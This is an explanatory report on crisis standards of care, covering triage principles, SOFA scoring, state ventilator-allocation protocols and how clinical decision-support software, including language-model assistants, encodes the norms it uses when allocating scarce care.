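# Clinical decision support under crisis standards of care: how medical AI should advise when there is not enough care for everyone

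## What crisis standards of care are and what decision-support software does

Crisis standards of care are the level of care, and the rules for sharing it, that apply when patients need more than a health system has, even after its staff have stretched resources as far as possible. Governments and hospitals plan them for pandemics, earthquakes, hurricanes and terrorist attacks. Clinical decision support software advises clinicians about a patient. It may warn of a dangerous dose, estimate the risk of death or answer a doctor's typed question. Its makers design it for ordinary conditions and assume that the right advice about a patient is whatever is best for that patient. This assumption fails in a crisis, because the bed the software recommends for one patient may be the last one, and other patients may need it too.

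### The three stages of care

The term "crisis standards of care" comes from American disaster planning. In 2004, two federal health agencies convened experts to ask how medicine should work when a mass-casualty event exhausts supplies. During the H1N1 influenza pandemic in 2009, the government asked the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine, for national guidance. In a letter report that September, the Institute of Medicine (2009) defined crisis standards of care as a "substantial change in usual healthcare operations" and in the level of care it is possible to deliver, made necessary by a pervasive or catastrophic disaster. Under this definition, a state government formally declares the change, which gives clinicians specific legal powers and protections when they allocate scarce resources.

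The committee held that a disaster changes the situation but not the ethics of medicine. Clinicians still owe each patient the best care they can reasonably give. When a treatment is scarce, the committee held, they may give it preferentially to the patients most likely to benefit. It called the move into crisis care "a forced choice", since carrying on as usual would very likely mean more deaths.

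The committee's letter and its much longer 2012 report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Crisis Standards of Care*, place care on a continuum with three stages. Conventional care uses the usual space, staff and supplies, even if it uses all of them. After a bus crash, for example, a hospital calls in its off-duty nurses and fills every bed, and each patient gets the same care as on any other day. Contingency care adapts space, staff or supplies while keeping results nearly the same. ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Care and Scarce Resource Decision-Making*, a chapter of the US health department's online guidebook for hospitals, gives the example of a hospital that looks after intensive-care patients in the area where people normally wake from anaesthesia.

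Crisis care begins when some patients must end up worse off than they usually would. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the staff of an intensive care unit at Bellevue Hospital expected to lose power and had six working electrical outlets for 50 patients. They drew up a list of who would get one. The journalist Sheri Fink told this story at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Crisis Standards of Care* (2021). She added that the head nurse thought the staff had lacked guidance on how to tell the families of the patients who were not on the list.

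The line between contingency and crisis is blurred in practice. A ventilator is either available or not, but a hospital can gradually shorten dialysis sessions or assign each nurse more patients. Hick, Hanfling and colleagues (2021), in *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, found that staff were unsure whether they were in a crisis because there were no agreed triggers for such elastic resources. A hospital can also be in crisis over one resource while having plenty of everything else. According to ASPR TRACIE, a shortage of one life-sustaining drug with no reasonable substitute may be enough. The formal declaration in the 2009 definition fits such cases badly, and the guidebook's description of crisis standards omits it.

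### Triage and the SOFA score

Triage means sorting patients by priority for treatment. In an emergency department, it normally determines who waits, and everyone is eventually treated. In crisis care, it can determine who gets a resource at all. An allocation rule is the stated rule for which patients get that resource and in what order.

Some triage leaves no room for software. In May 2011 a tornado struck a hospital in Joplin, Missouri, with 183 patients inside. Emergency physicians put in breathing tubes and stopped bleeding in the dark, while the drug cabinets' electronic controls were not working, and decided on the spot which procedures could not wait for a safer place. The 2012 committee called this reactive triage. Proactive triage comes later in an incident, or in a slow one such as a pandemic, once managers know what resources they have and what is on its way. A triage team of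 clinicians and others who are not treating the patient can then make the decisions or advise on them. The Institute of Medicine committee listed a decision-support tool for life-sustaining treatment among the components of a proper crisis plan.

The tool that planners most often reached for was the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. European intensive-care specialists devised it at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 and published it in 1996, as *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* recounts. A clinician gives each of six organ systems between 0 and 4 points, higher being worse:

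- lungs, from how well oxygen passes into the blood;
- blood clotting, from the platelet count;
- liver, from bilirubin, a waste product that a failing liver leaves in the blood;
- heart and circulation, from blood pressure and the drugs needed to sustain it;
- brain, from the level of consciousness;
- kidneys, from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, or from urine output.

The total runs from 0 to 24. A patient with pneumonia might have 3 points for the lungs, 2 for the kidneys and 1 for the circulation, for a total of 6. If the lungs and kidneys each improve by a point overnight, the score falls to 4. The score is called "sequential" because it is repeated to follow a patient's course.

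*Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025) points out that the SOFA score was designed to describe organ failure, not to predict death, although higher scores do go with higher mortality. A 2025 revision updated the score for current treatments, but it ranks patients by risk of death only slightly better than the original. The original score depended partly on what treatment a patient was receiving, whereas the revision has rules for patients who qualify for organ support that is not available, which matters in a crisis.

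On an ordinary ward, a high SOFA score is a reason to do more for a patient. In their crisis plans, many state planners took the same score, computed the same way, as a sign of a poor chance of survival, and so gave patients with high scores lower priority for a ventilator.

Initial triage determines who first receives a resource, and reassessment determines later whether they keep it. Taking a ventilator away from someone who still needs it is more serious than not starting one. Hick and colleagues would allow this only if more than one expert agrees that the patient who would receive the ventilator instead has a significantly better chance of survival, and only after the first patient has been on it long enough to show that it is not helping. That time depends on the disease. Fink told the same workshop that, according to studies done after the H1N1 pandemic, patients had needed longer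 on a ventilator to improve than the standard period. Clinicians who reassessed strictly at the standard time could therefore have taken ventilators from people who were going to recover.

### Kinds of decision support

The oldest decision support software follows fixed rules that people write by hand. For example, it shows an alert when a patient's potassium passes a set level or when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Similarly, an order set is a prepared list of tests, drugs and doses for a given condition, which the doctor can accept or edit. A SOFA calculator in the electronic health record also uses fixed rules, so the same inputs always give the same score and anyone can check the sum.

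A learned risk model uses a formula that a computer has fitted to the records of past patients whose outcomes are known, rather than a rule written by a person. The formula turns a new patient's record into a probability, for example of dying in hospital or of needing intensive care within a day. Staff may see the number or only an alert when it crosses a threshold. Because the past patients received the hospital's normal care, the formula predicts risk under that care, which the hospital cannot give everyone in a crisis.

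Language-model assistants are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. A doctor can paste in a patient's notes and ask what to do next. The assistant has no fixed list of inputs, so the doctor can include a sentence such as "we have one bed left" along with the blood results. How the assistant responds to that sentence depends on its training and on the instructions from its developer and the hospital.

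There is demand for such help. In a talk recorded in the National Academies' *Evolving Crisis Standards of Care and Ongoing Lessons from COVID-19* (2022), Dan Hanfling, one of the leaders of the 2009 committee, listed the lack of tools for bedside decisions among the failures of the COVID-19 response. He was less sure that clinicians should use some of the existing tools at the point of care when demand for care is high. Hick and colleagues want machine learning to produce better triage scores, with close monitoring for new inequities.

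### Where a tool carries norms

Hick and colleagues write that "no triage process is value-neutral", and the same is true of software that never mentions triage. For example, a hospital's risk model might recommend intensive care for every ward patient with more than a 20 per cent risk of dying. If four patients are above that threshold and the unit has one free bed, the software still recommends intensive care for all four. Each recommendation is correct by the standard the software's makers set, but staff can follow only one.

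Suppose, for illustration, that someone knew what the bed would do for each of the four.

| Patient | Risk of death on the ward | Risk of death in intensive care | Gain in chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| B | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| C | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| D | 85% | 80% | 5 points |

The first norm is in the choice of what the tool predicts. This model estimates only the risk on the ward, and anyone who ranks patients by that risk will give the bed to D, who gains least from it. Ranking by the chance of survival in intensive care puts A first. Ranking by incremental benefit, shown in the last column, puts B first. Incremental benefit is a patient's chance of survival with the resource minus the chance without it. The expected number of survivors among the four is 1.90 if the bed stays empty and 2.15 if B gets it, which is the most that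 any choice can achieve. Whether that number should be maximised is a moral question, and the model's designers began to answer it when they chose an outcome to predict.

Whoever set the threshold at 20 per cent weighed the harm of missing a deteriorating patient against the waste of an unnecessary admission, at a time when another bed could usually be found. When only one bed is left, an obvious fix is to raise the threshold until only one patient exceeds it. At 80 per cent, the software recommends intensive care only for D. This stops it from recommending more admissions than there are beds, but the bed goes to the patient who would benefit least.

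The options on the screen also carry a norm. This tool offers admission to intensive care or continued care on the ward. According to ASPR TRACIE, a hospital with a shortfall can move patients out, bring resources in or allocate what it has, and should usually pursue all of these at once. The screen omits transfer to another hospital, a makeshift bed in the recovery area, referral to the triage team, and palliative care for patients who go without intensive care. A doctor who considers only the two listed options will choose between patients sooner than the shortage requires.

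Finally, a tool is built for someone's benefit, and this model considers one patient at a time. Its advice about B is the same whether or not A, C and D exist. Under the scheme in the National Academy of Sciences report, this is right for most of the continuum, because decisions through contingency care stay centred on the patient, though clinicians also try to conserve supplies. Past the trigger for crisis care, decisions centre on the community, and clinicians must weigh each patient's needs against other people's. A crisis mode is a configuration of the software that follows an approved crisis allocation rule in place of the usual settings. The example suggests that this mode has to change more than the threshold applied to the old prediction.

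These norms are easier to find in some tools than in others. In an order set, they are in the defaults, such as dialysis three times a week, which a pharmacist or kidney specialist can read and change. In a learned model, some of them are harder to see because they come from the choice of outcome and training data. A language model may have no single setting to inspect, so the hospital has to find the norms by testing the model on cases.

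### What happened in COVID-19

American planners entered the pandemic expecting to ration ventilators by formal procedure, but this hardly happened. Hick and colleagues knew of no hospital that had triaged ventilators openly. Arizona and New Mexico had formally declared crisis standards that allowed ventilator triage, but apparently no hospital in either state used that permission. New York had long-standing guidance for such a pandemic but never put it into effect, which *COVID in NYC* criticises.

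Instead, physicians rationed care at the bedside. Some told Hick and colleagues in confidence that they had not offered ventilators to patients who would have been offered one in normal times, often because they relied on early death rates for older patients that were too high. Some thought supplies were shorter than they were. In one hospital, a clinician did not know that the state had just delivered several ventilators and found out barely in time.

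Butler, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *US Clinicians’ Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care*, interviewed 61 clinicians from 15 states in April and May 2020. None reported that their hospital had moved to crisis care, yet some had chosen who would get dialysis. In one intensive care unit, the doctors chose a 35-year-old with no other illnesses from five or six candidates. At another hospital, with three patients and capacity for one, the chief medical officer joined the ward round and made the choice, which the clinician who described it called "pretty arbitrary". Other kidney specialists cut dialysis sessions to two hours so that more people could have some treatment. One said, "Everybody gets a little bit of bad care". Many of the interviewees saw these decisions as ordinary clinical judgement rather than rationing.

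Neither source gives a rate. Butler and colleagues sought out people who had experienced shortages or planned for them, most of them at large academic hospitals, and Hick and colleagues drew on private accounts. Still, both describe the same pattern. Software that entered crisis mode only when a hospital announced crisis care would have stayed on its usual settings in every hospital described by the 61 clinicians in Butler's study, including those where doctors were deciding which patient to dialyse.

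## Which patients should come first: the competing principles

Before software can advise on who should get scarce care, someone has to decide which facts about a patient count, and how much. The doctors in Butler and colleagues' study who picked a 35-year-old for dialysis could rely on their own judgement instead. Medicine alone cannot settle which facts should count because, as Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel argued in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), biomedical facts determine a patient's prognosis, but what to do about the prognosis is a question of values.

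The three ethicists assessed eight simple principles and found none adequate alone. Some are insufficient, meaning they leave out something that matters, but they can still be part of a good rule. Others are flawed, meaning they take into account something that should not matter, such as wealth, and they make any rule that includes them flawed too.

### Urgency, lives and years

Sickest first means giving the resource to whoever has the worst prospects without it. Its defenders appeal to the "rule of rescue", the conviction that we must try to save a person who is about to die. They add that healthier patients may recover unaided, or that doctors can save them later. Persad and colleagues class the principle as flawed because it leaves out what treatment will achieve. It also favours the person who is sickest today over someone with a slower disease who will be just as sick next month, when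 there may be nothing left. The argument that doctors can save healthier patients later holds if the shortage will soon pass, though even then nobody can guarantee those patients another chance.

Saving the most lives treats every life as valuable and avoids comparing one with another. In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) ranked maximising benefits above all other values in a pandemic, because it is hard to ask health workers and the public for sacrifices that will not save people. A person can agree without being a utilitarian, someone who judges policies by total benefit. The University of Pittsburgh's model policy for hospitals, *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), argues that each person has a claim on society to be protected from early death, and that society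 should meet as many of these claims as it can.

The usual objection to saving the most lives is that it treats all survivors alike. White and Lo (2020) argued in *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds* that many people would favour a patient who stands to lose 40 years of life over one whose chronic illness will be fatal within a few years. This is the argument for saving the most life-years. American rules for lung transplants already counted expected survival after the operation. But a total of life-years doesn't reflect who gets them. Persad and colleagues compared saving one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years with saving three 70-year-olds who would live 10 years each. Saving the 20-year-old gains twice as many life-years but saves a third as many people, and they thought it unclear which choice was right.

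Disability-rights advocates objected that the rule would give lower priority to people whose disabilities shorten life, even if the disability had no effect on their chance of surviving the present illness. Poverty shortens lives too, so the rule would penalise people twice for the same disadvantage. Advocates also feared that triage teams given a list of serious conditions would judge everyone with a listed condition alike, instead of assessing each patient.

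These criticisms changed the rules. The Pittsburgh model policy that White and Lo described in March 2020 scored patients partly on illnesses that affect longer-term survival. By April 2021 the University of Pittsburgh had dropped long-term life expectancy, so a patient expected to live three more years ranked equally with one expected to live 30. The university kept a penalty for patients whom doctors expect to die within a year from an end-stage condition, and deliberately listed no examples. Massachusetts officials revised the Department of Public Health's *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) after comments from advocates for disabled people, older adults and communities of colour, and the revised guidance has the same one-year limit.

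Both sides reject excluding whole groups outright. Some earlier guidelines barred patients with severe heart failure or severe cognitive impairment from intensive care. White and Lo objected that these guidelines judged patients with some diagnoses, but not others, by long-term prognosis or daily functioning, without explaining why. They also thought exclusions were too rigid for a crisis in which a ventilator shortage might end within days.

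### Age

The argument for putting the young first is that a person who dies at 20 has had less life than one who dies at 70, and so is worse off. Applied strictly, this would send most resources to infants. Persad and colleagues thought that was wrong because a 20-year-old, unlike an infant, has plans under way and has been raised and educated by others for years. Their proposal, the complete lives system, therefore gives people between roughly 15 and 40 the best chance of receiving care. It also includes prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and, in public health emergencies, a person's usefulness in saving others.

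Critics call giving priority to younger patients ageism. Persad and colleagues reply that age is unlike race or sex, since everyone who is 65 was once 25. A rule that favours 25-year-olds can therefore treat people equally over their whole lives. This reply is weaker in a sudden pandemic, because today's 70-year-olds had no such priority when they were 25. The Center for HIV Law and Policy's principles for rationing in New York, which come mainly from disability law, also rule out allocation by age.

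White and Lo took a middle position, using age only to break ties. The University of Pittsburgh kept this tiebreaker in 2021. It answered critics concerned about disability by arguing that people with cystic fibrosis or Down's syndrome tend to face death from COVID-19 at younger ages, so some priority for the young would help them.

### Chance and queueing

A lottery gives everyone the same chance, needs almost no information and is hard to corrupt. But used alone, it would choose at random between a patient who could gain 40 years and one who could gain four months. *Setting Up a Just and Fair ICU Triage Process during a Pandemic*, a systematic review, adds that lotteries overlook the inequities that made some people sicker. Few people defend a lottery for everybody. Emanuel and colleagues would use one among patients with similar prognoses, where doctors under time pressure would otherwise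 guess at small differences.

The American Thoracic Society, a body of lung specialists, once defended first come, first served for intensive care as a kind of natural lottery. The rule also spares doctors from taking treatment away from a patient who already has it. But it favors people who live near a hospital, hear news early or can leave work, because they tend to arrive first. Emanuel and colleagues point out that it also shuts out people who fall ill late, perhaps because they followed public health advice. These researchers accept queues for kidneys because those patients can survive while they wait.

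### Usefulness and disadvantage

There are two arguments for putting essential workers first. The first is that a nurse who recovers can save others. Emanuel and colleagues admit that this is uncertain for ventilators, because a nurse sick enough to need one may not return to work in time. The second is reciprocity, which means giving something back to people who took risks for everyone else. Persad and colleagues would limit reciprocity to irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses. The University of Pittsburgh extends it to grocery clerks, farm workers and bus drivers, who faced a high risk of infection, even though they are easier to replace.

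A persistent worry is that priority by occupation will be abused. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle that allocated scarce dialysis machines favoured parents and churchgoers. In March 2020, Emanuel and colleagues noted that wealthy and famous people had already been tested for coronavirus ahead of health workers. A published list of occupations limits favouritism at the bedside, though people will still argue about which ones belong on it.

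One argument for correcting for social disadvantage is that poorer patients and patients of colour tend to arrive with more chronic disease and therefore worse severity scores, so a rule based only on survival would turn more of them away. The University of Pittsburgh's remedy uses the Area Deprivation Index, which rates a neighbourhood's disadvantage from 1 to 10 using 17 measures such as income and education. Patients from neighbourhoods rated 8 or above get a one-point improvement in their priority score. Staff can look up an address in under a minute, whereas using a patient's own race would face legal and political barriers.

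*Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines for the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a guide for hospitals in Fresno, California, opposes correcting the score before there is good evidence for doing so. The guide argues that without that evidence, the correction is a well-meant guess at both the harm and the remedy, and that hospitals should treat people equally and monitor the results. Supporters of the correction can answer that an uncorrected score is not neutral either. The Fresno objection still applies to the size of the correction, because the University of Pittsburgh does not estimate the harm that one point is meant to offset.

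### One ventilator and two patients

Suppose two patients will die without a ventilator, and only one ventilator is available. The first is 30, has a 50 per cent chance of surviving on it, and would live another 50 years after recovering. The second is 70, has a 60 per cent chance of surviving on it, and would live another 15 years after recovering.

| Principle | Choice | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
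| Sickest first | Tie | Both die without the ventilator |
| Most lives saved | 70-year-old | 0.6 expected survivors against 0.5 |
| Most life-years saved | 30-year-old | 0.5 × 50 = 25 expected years against 0.6 × 15 = 9 |
| Priority to the young | 30-year-old | Has had less of life |
| Lottery | Either, with equal chances | 0.55 expected survivors on average |
| First come, first served | Whoever arrived first | Prognosis and age do not count |
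| Essential workers first | Whichever patient is one | No answer if both or neither are |
| Correction for disadvantage | Depends on address | Adjusts another principle's ranking |

The 30-year-old comes first on life-years by a wide margin, and the result would reverse only if they had fewer than 18 years left. But a young patient whose disability left them 10 years to live would lose the ventilator, with 5 expected years against 9. The disability advocates had this kind of case in mind.

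Emanuel and colleagues would compare how long patients are likely to live only when their chances of survival are similar, but they do not say how close those chances must be. If a 30-year-old has a 50 per cent chance of survival and a 70-year-old has a 60 per cent chance, the 30-year-old gets the ventilator if those chances count as similar, and the 70-year-old gets it if they do not. Someone has to decide how large a difference still counts as similar before a program can apply the rule.

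### Does a crisis change the values?

In 2009, the Institute of Medicine committee held that a disaster changes the situation but not the ethics. On that view, a hospital that switches from treating the sickest first to treating those most likely to survive has not given up a principle, and a good argument supports it. In an ordinary emergency department everyone gets treated eventually, so taking the most urgent patients first also saves the most lives. When there is treatment for only one of two patients, the same aim favours the one who will gain more from it. Similarly, Emanuel and colleagues expected the aim of saving lives to favour older people for vaccines, because COVID-19 killed them more often, but often to favour younger people for ventilators.

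Three economists have modelled the shift as a change in how much a society cares about inequality. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, first posted in January 2026, combine two criteria. The utilitarian one looks at the average chance of survival. The Rawlsian one, after the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at the worst-off person's chance. They score a policy for sharing out ventilators as

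v = (1 − ρ(v)) × x̄ + ρ(v) × x_min

Here x̄ is the average chance of survival under the policy, x_min is the lowest anyone has, and v is society's overall welfare. The weight on the worst-off, ρ(v), lies between 0 and 1 and rises with welfare. So v appears on both sides: welfare sets the weight, and the weight helps to set welfare. A policy's score is the value of v that makes the two sides equal. In the simplest case, where ρ(v) = v, the solution is

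v = x̄ / (1 + x̄ − x_min)

The circularity solves a problem with simple thresholds, which can leave a hospital switching endlessly between criteria. Suppose a ventilator would raise one patient's chance of survival from 10 to 20 per cent and another's from 50 to 100, and that a hospital uses the utilitarian criterion whenever welfare is below 0.4 and the Rawlsian one otherwise. The utilitarian criterion gives the ventilator to the stronger patient and produces a welfare of 0.55, so the hospital would switch to the Rawlsian criterion. That gives the ventilator to the weaker patient and produces a welfare of 0.2, so the hospital would switch back. A crisis mode triggered by survival rates could flip back and forth in the same way, which is a reason to tie it to supplies instead.

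In the example of the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old, the formula gives 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20 if the younger patient gets the ventilator and 0.30 / 1.30 = 0.23 if the older one does. The result favors the 70-year-old at any weight on the worst-off below the maximum, because the patient who goes without has no chance in either case.

A larger example, using survival figures from one of the economists' illustrations, shows where such a change would matter. Of 100 patients, 18 are weak, and a ventilator doubles their chance of survival from 10 to 20 per cent. The other 82 are strong, and a ventilator doubles their chance from 50 to 100 per cent. For comparison, the last column shows a planner who always gives equal weight to the average and to the worst-off.

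| Ventilators | Expected survivors, strong first | Expected survivors, weak first | Choice under the model | Choice with fixed equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 72.8 | 65.6 | Weak first | Weak first |
| 30 | 57.8 | 50.6 | Strong first | Weak first |
| 10 | 47.8 | 43.8 | Strong first | Strong first |

With 10 ventilators, some weak patients go without whatever the planner does, so the lowest chance of survival stays at 10 per cent and only the average can improve. Both planners then put the strong first, and the facts alone explain this switch. With either 60 or 30 ventilators, putting the weak first doubles the lowest chance and reduces expected survivors by 7.2. Yet the model puts the weak first with 60 ventilators and the strong first with 30. This is a real change in values, and it affects the decision only when the shortage is moderate.

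Echenique and colleagues support this shift with an axiom, a basic assumption about social preferences: a society that prefers an unequal outcome to an equal one must still prefer it when everyone's welfare shrinks in the same proportion. They reason that inequality is tolerable for the sake of survival but not in times of plenty. But they also work out the consequences of the opposite axiom and give cases that fit it, such as Indonesia directing scholarships to its poorest students during the 1997 Asian financial crisis. The model therefore shows that the shift is coherent, but not that a crisis requires it.

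It also assumes that a ventilator multiplies everyone's chance of survival by the same factor, so that the strongest patients always gain most. In the earlier example of four patients and one bed, the patient with the best odds gained 15 points and a sicker one gained 25. Where weaker patients gain more, both criteria often favour them, and in those cases neither has to be traded off against the other.

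In a severe shortage, the move to giving ventilators to the patients most likely to survive mostly reflects new facts, but the doctor's duty does change. White and Lo accept that in such an emergency, doing the most good for the greatest number may override the obligation to put the individual patient first. Treating the sickest first is also more than a way of saving lives. When Persad and colleagues wrote, donated livers and hearts went to the sickest patients first, although the shortage of organs was permanent.

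### How four states combined the principles

New York published some of the first American ventilator guidelines in 2007. The 2015 revision, the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines*, is meant to save the most lives, judged only by survival of the acute illness. According to White and Lo, Pennsylvania endorsed an approach that combines several principles on 23 March 2020. They give the University of Pittsburgh's model policy as an example. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring in New York and Colorado. Maryland's current rule is in the Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network's *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2022).

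| Protocol | Chance of surviving now | Other illnesses | Age | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, 2015 | Three SOFA tiers: up to 7, 8–11, 12 or more | Not scored | Not scored | Lottery |
| Maryland, 2022 | 1–4 points for SOFA: up to 8, 9–11, 12–14, over 14 | 3 points if death before discharge is likely | Not scored | Judgement of who is likelier to survive, then lottery |
| Colorado, 2020 | 1–4 points for SOFA: up to 5, 6–9, 10–12, over 12 | Points from an index of illnesses | Counted in that index | Lottery |
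| Pittsburgh model, 2020 (the type Pennsylvania endorsed) | Points for severity of acute illness | Points for illnesses that limit longer-term survival | Tiebreaker only | Younger patient |

Lower scores mean higher priority in all four. The cut-offs matter as much as the principles. For example, a patient with a SOFA score of 8 is in the highest-priority band in Maryland but the second-highest in New York and Colorado. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* reports a test of New York's criteria and White and Lo's on the records of past intensive-care patients. The two sets of criteria gave lowest priority to 4.3 and 8.9 per cent of admissions, and picked out substantially different patients.

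Suppose the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old fall in the same severity band and have no other illnesses. New York's rule calls for a lottery. Maryland's gives priority to the 70-year-old, who is more likely to survive. Colorado's age points and the Pittsburgh model's tiebreaker both favour the 30-year-old. In Herington and colleagues' simulation, the rules that counted age also saved more lives, but disability and ageing advocates had reason to resist them.

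Maryland's rule shows the influence of those advocates, as Disability Rights Maryland and Justice in Aging helped to draft it. The 2021 version that Herington and colleagues simulated added 3 points if a patient was likely to die within a year. The 2022 version adds them only if the patient is likely to die before leaving hospital. The SOFA score includes a test of consciousness that partly depends on speech and movement, so the Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network tells triage teams to give a patient with quadriplegia the best movement score. In one of the network's worked cases, a 52-year-old with a SOFA score of 10 ranks ahead of a 24-year-old with a score of 13. Pregnant patients usually get a one-point credit.

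The same document has a different rule for intensive-care beds. Patients with higher scores get priority, and they receive points for urgent need as well as for their chance of survival. The last tiebreaker is time spent waiting. The plan therefore gives some weight to "sickest first" and "first come, first served" when allocating beds, though it avoids both for ventilators.

The 2021 version of the Pittsburgh policy replaced the SOFA score with a predicted risk of death in hospital. It gives 1 point for a risk below 25 per cent, 2 for 25 to 49, 3 for 50 to 75 and 4 above that, and the patient with the lower score has priority. The 30-year-old, with a 50 per cent risk, gets 3 points and the 70-year-old gets 2, so the ventilator goes to the 70-year-old. If the 30-year-old is an essential worker or lives in a deprived neighbourhood, they lose a point, the scores tie and the ventilator goes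 to the younger patient. The same would happen if the 30-year-old's predicted risk were 49 per cent instead of 50.

The penalty for end-stage illness is much larger, at 4 points. A patient with a 20 per cent risk of dying in hospital and less than a year to live scores 5, and so ranks below a patient with an 80 per cent risk and no such illness, who scores 4. If the aim is to save the most lives, this order is the wrong way round. It makes sense only if great weight is given to the second patient's extra years of life, which the policy has otherwise stopped counting.

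Anyone turning these documents into software also has to check the wording. New York's executive summary gives the lowest access to patients most likely to die without treatment and those least likely to die with it. Taken literally, that puts the patients a ventilator helps most in last place. The summary evidently swaps "with" and "without", since the rest of the passage gives priority to patients whom a ventilator would most likely save.

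### Taking a ventilator away

People who agree about who should get an available ventilator may still disagree about removing one from a patient who is using it. Powell, Christ and Birkhead report in *Allocation of Ventilators in a Public Health Disaster* that New York's first guidelines proposed both withholding and withdrawing ventilators. Emanuel and colleagues agree, arguing that taking a ventilator from one patient to save another "is not an act of killing" and that doctors may do it without the first patient's agreement, though hospitals should warn patients of the possibility on admission.

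The strongest argument for allowing hospitals to take patients off ventilators is that under a ban, whoever arrived first would keep the machine, so the hospital would be allocating every ventilator already in use first come, first served. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health warns that this could be unjust as a crisis worsens.

But doctors normally withdraw a ventilator only if the patient or family agrees, and Emanuel and colleagues expect some clinicians to refuse. Patients who were on ventilators before the crisis rules began also had no warning that their treatment was conditional. To set expectations, White and Lo propose presenting ventilation from the start as a time-limited trial, though not too short a one. When officials asked the Maryland Attorney General in 2015 about the state's power to ration ventilators, the reply did not address whether it is right to remove a struggling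 patient from one to make room for another.

The protocols are more cautious than the general argument. Maryland allows a seven-day trial. The University of Pittsburgh policy bases the length on the disease and allows longer trials for patients with certain disabilities. Both protect people who arrive with their own long-term ventilator from losing it to someone else. Under the Pittsburgh policy, a family can challenge an initial decision only by claiming an error in the scoring, but an appeal against withdrawal goes to an independent committee of at least three people.

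The Pittsburgh policy also sets a different test for withdrawal. Other patients must be waiting, and the patient on the ventilator must have become substantially worse. Suppose the 30-year-old has been on the ventilator for two days and still has a 50 per cent chance of survival when the 70-year-old arrives with a 60 per cent chance. Emanuel and colleagues' argument would seem to allow the exchange, for a gain of 0.1 expected survivors. Under the Pittsburgh policy, the 30-year-old, whose chance has not fallen, keeps the ventilator, but a program that re-ranked everyone each morning by the initial score would give it to the 70-year-old.

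## Predicting who will survive and who will benefit

The rules of New York, Maryland, Colorado and Pittsburgh treat age and long-term illness differently, but all use a forecast of whether the patient will survive. Most American plans base this forecast on the SOFA score. According to CHEST's *Operationalizing Crisis Standards of Care*, the score is a core component of 58 per cent of state protocols, and 55.6 per cent of published triage protocols exclude patients who score above 11 from critical care. If the forecast is inaccurate, a hospital that follows such a protocol will turn away patients who would have lived with critical care and admit others who die despite it.

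### How well SOFA ranks patients who need a ventilator

Researchers usually judge a forecast like this by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the forecast gave a higher risk of death to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1.0. The measure suits triage because a team with one ventilator and two patients has to make much the same comparison.

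Robert Raschke and colleagues tested the SOFA score on 675 adults with COVID-19 pneumonia who went on a ventilator in the spring or summer of 2020, in 18 intensive care units in the south-western United States. Nearly 60 per cent died or left for hospice care. Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.59 for the score (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 0.63). Age alone had a higher AUROC, 0.66.

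The separate organ scores suggest why. More than four in five patients had 3 or 4 points for the lungs, and over 94 per cent had 0 or 1 for each of blood clotting, circulation and the liver. Most of these patients had badly failing lungs but little wrong with their other organs, so a total over six organ systems barely distinguished them. The median total was 6, and New York's rule puts everyone with a score up to 7 in its top tier, so at least half of them would have shared the highest priority.

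Jezmir, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) examined the effects of such ties in *Performance of Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines*. They studied 2,272 adults with COVID-19 who went on a ventilator on their first day in intensive care at 68 American hospitals. They compared New York's rule, a slightly modified version of Colorado's, which adds points for other illnesses, and a hypothetical rule that uses the raw SOFA score without tiers. They calculated each rule's AUROC for death within 28 days. They also drew thousands of random groups of two or five patients, each with at least one survivor and one patient who died, and had each rule choose one patient per group.

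| Rule | AUROC | Pairs decided without a lottery | Survivor chosen in those pairs | Groups of five decided without a lottery | Survivor chosen in those groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | 0.61 | 51% | 72% | 6% | 64% |
| Colorado, modified | 0.67 | 77% | 72% | 58% | 74% |
| Raw SOFA | 0.64 | 89% | 65% | 78% | 66% |

With five candidates, New York's rule is almost a pure lottery. It chose a survivor 61 per cent of the time when choices made by lottery are included, a figure that mostly reflects the share of candidates who survived. Colorado's rule chose a survivor 70 per cent of the time. Using age to break ties raised New York's figure to 71 per cent.

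Tiers do have an advantage, though. When two patients were compared, New York's rule produced a decision less often than the raw score did, but its decisions were right more often, because it separates patients only when they fall in different tiers. A hospital that replaces tiers with raw scores gets more decisions, but many of the extra ones rest on differences that mean very little.

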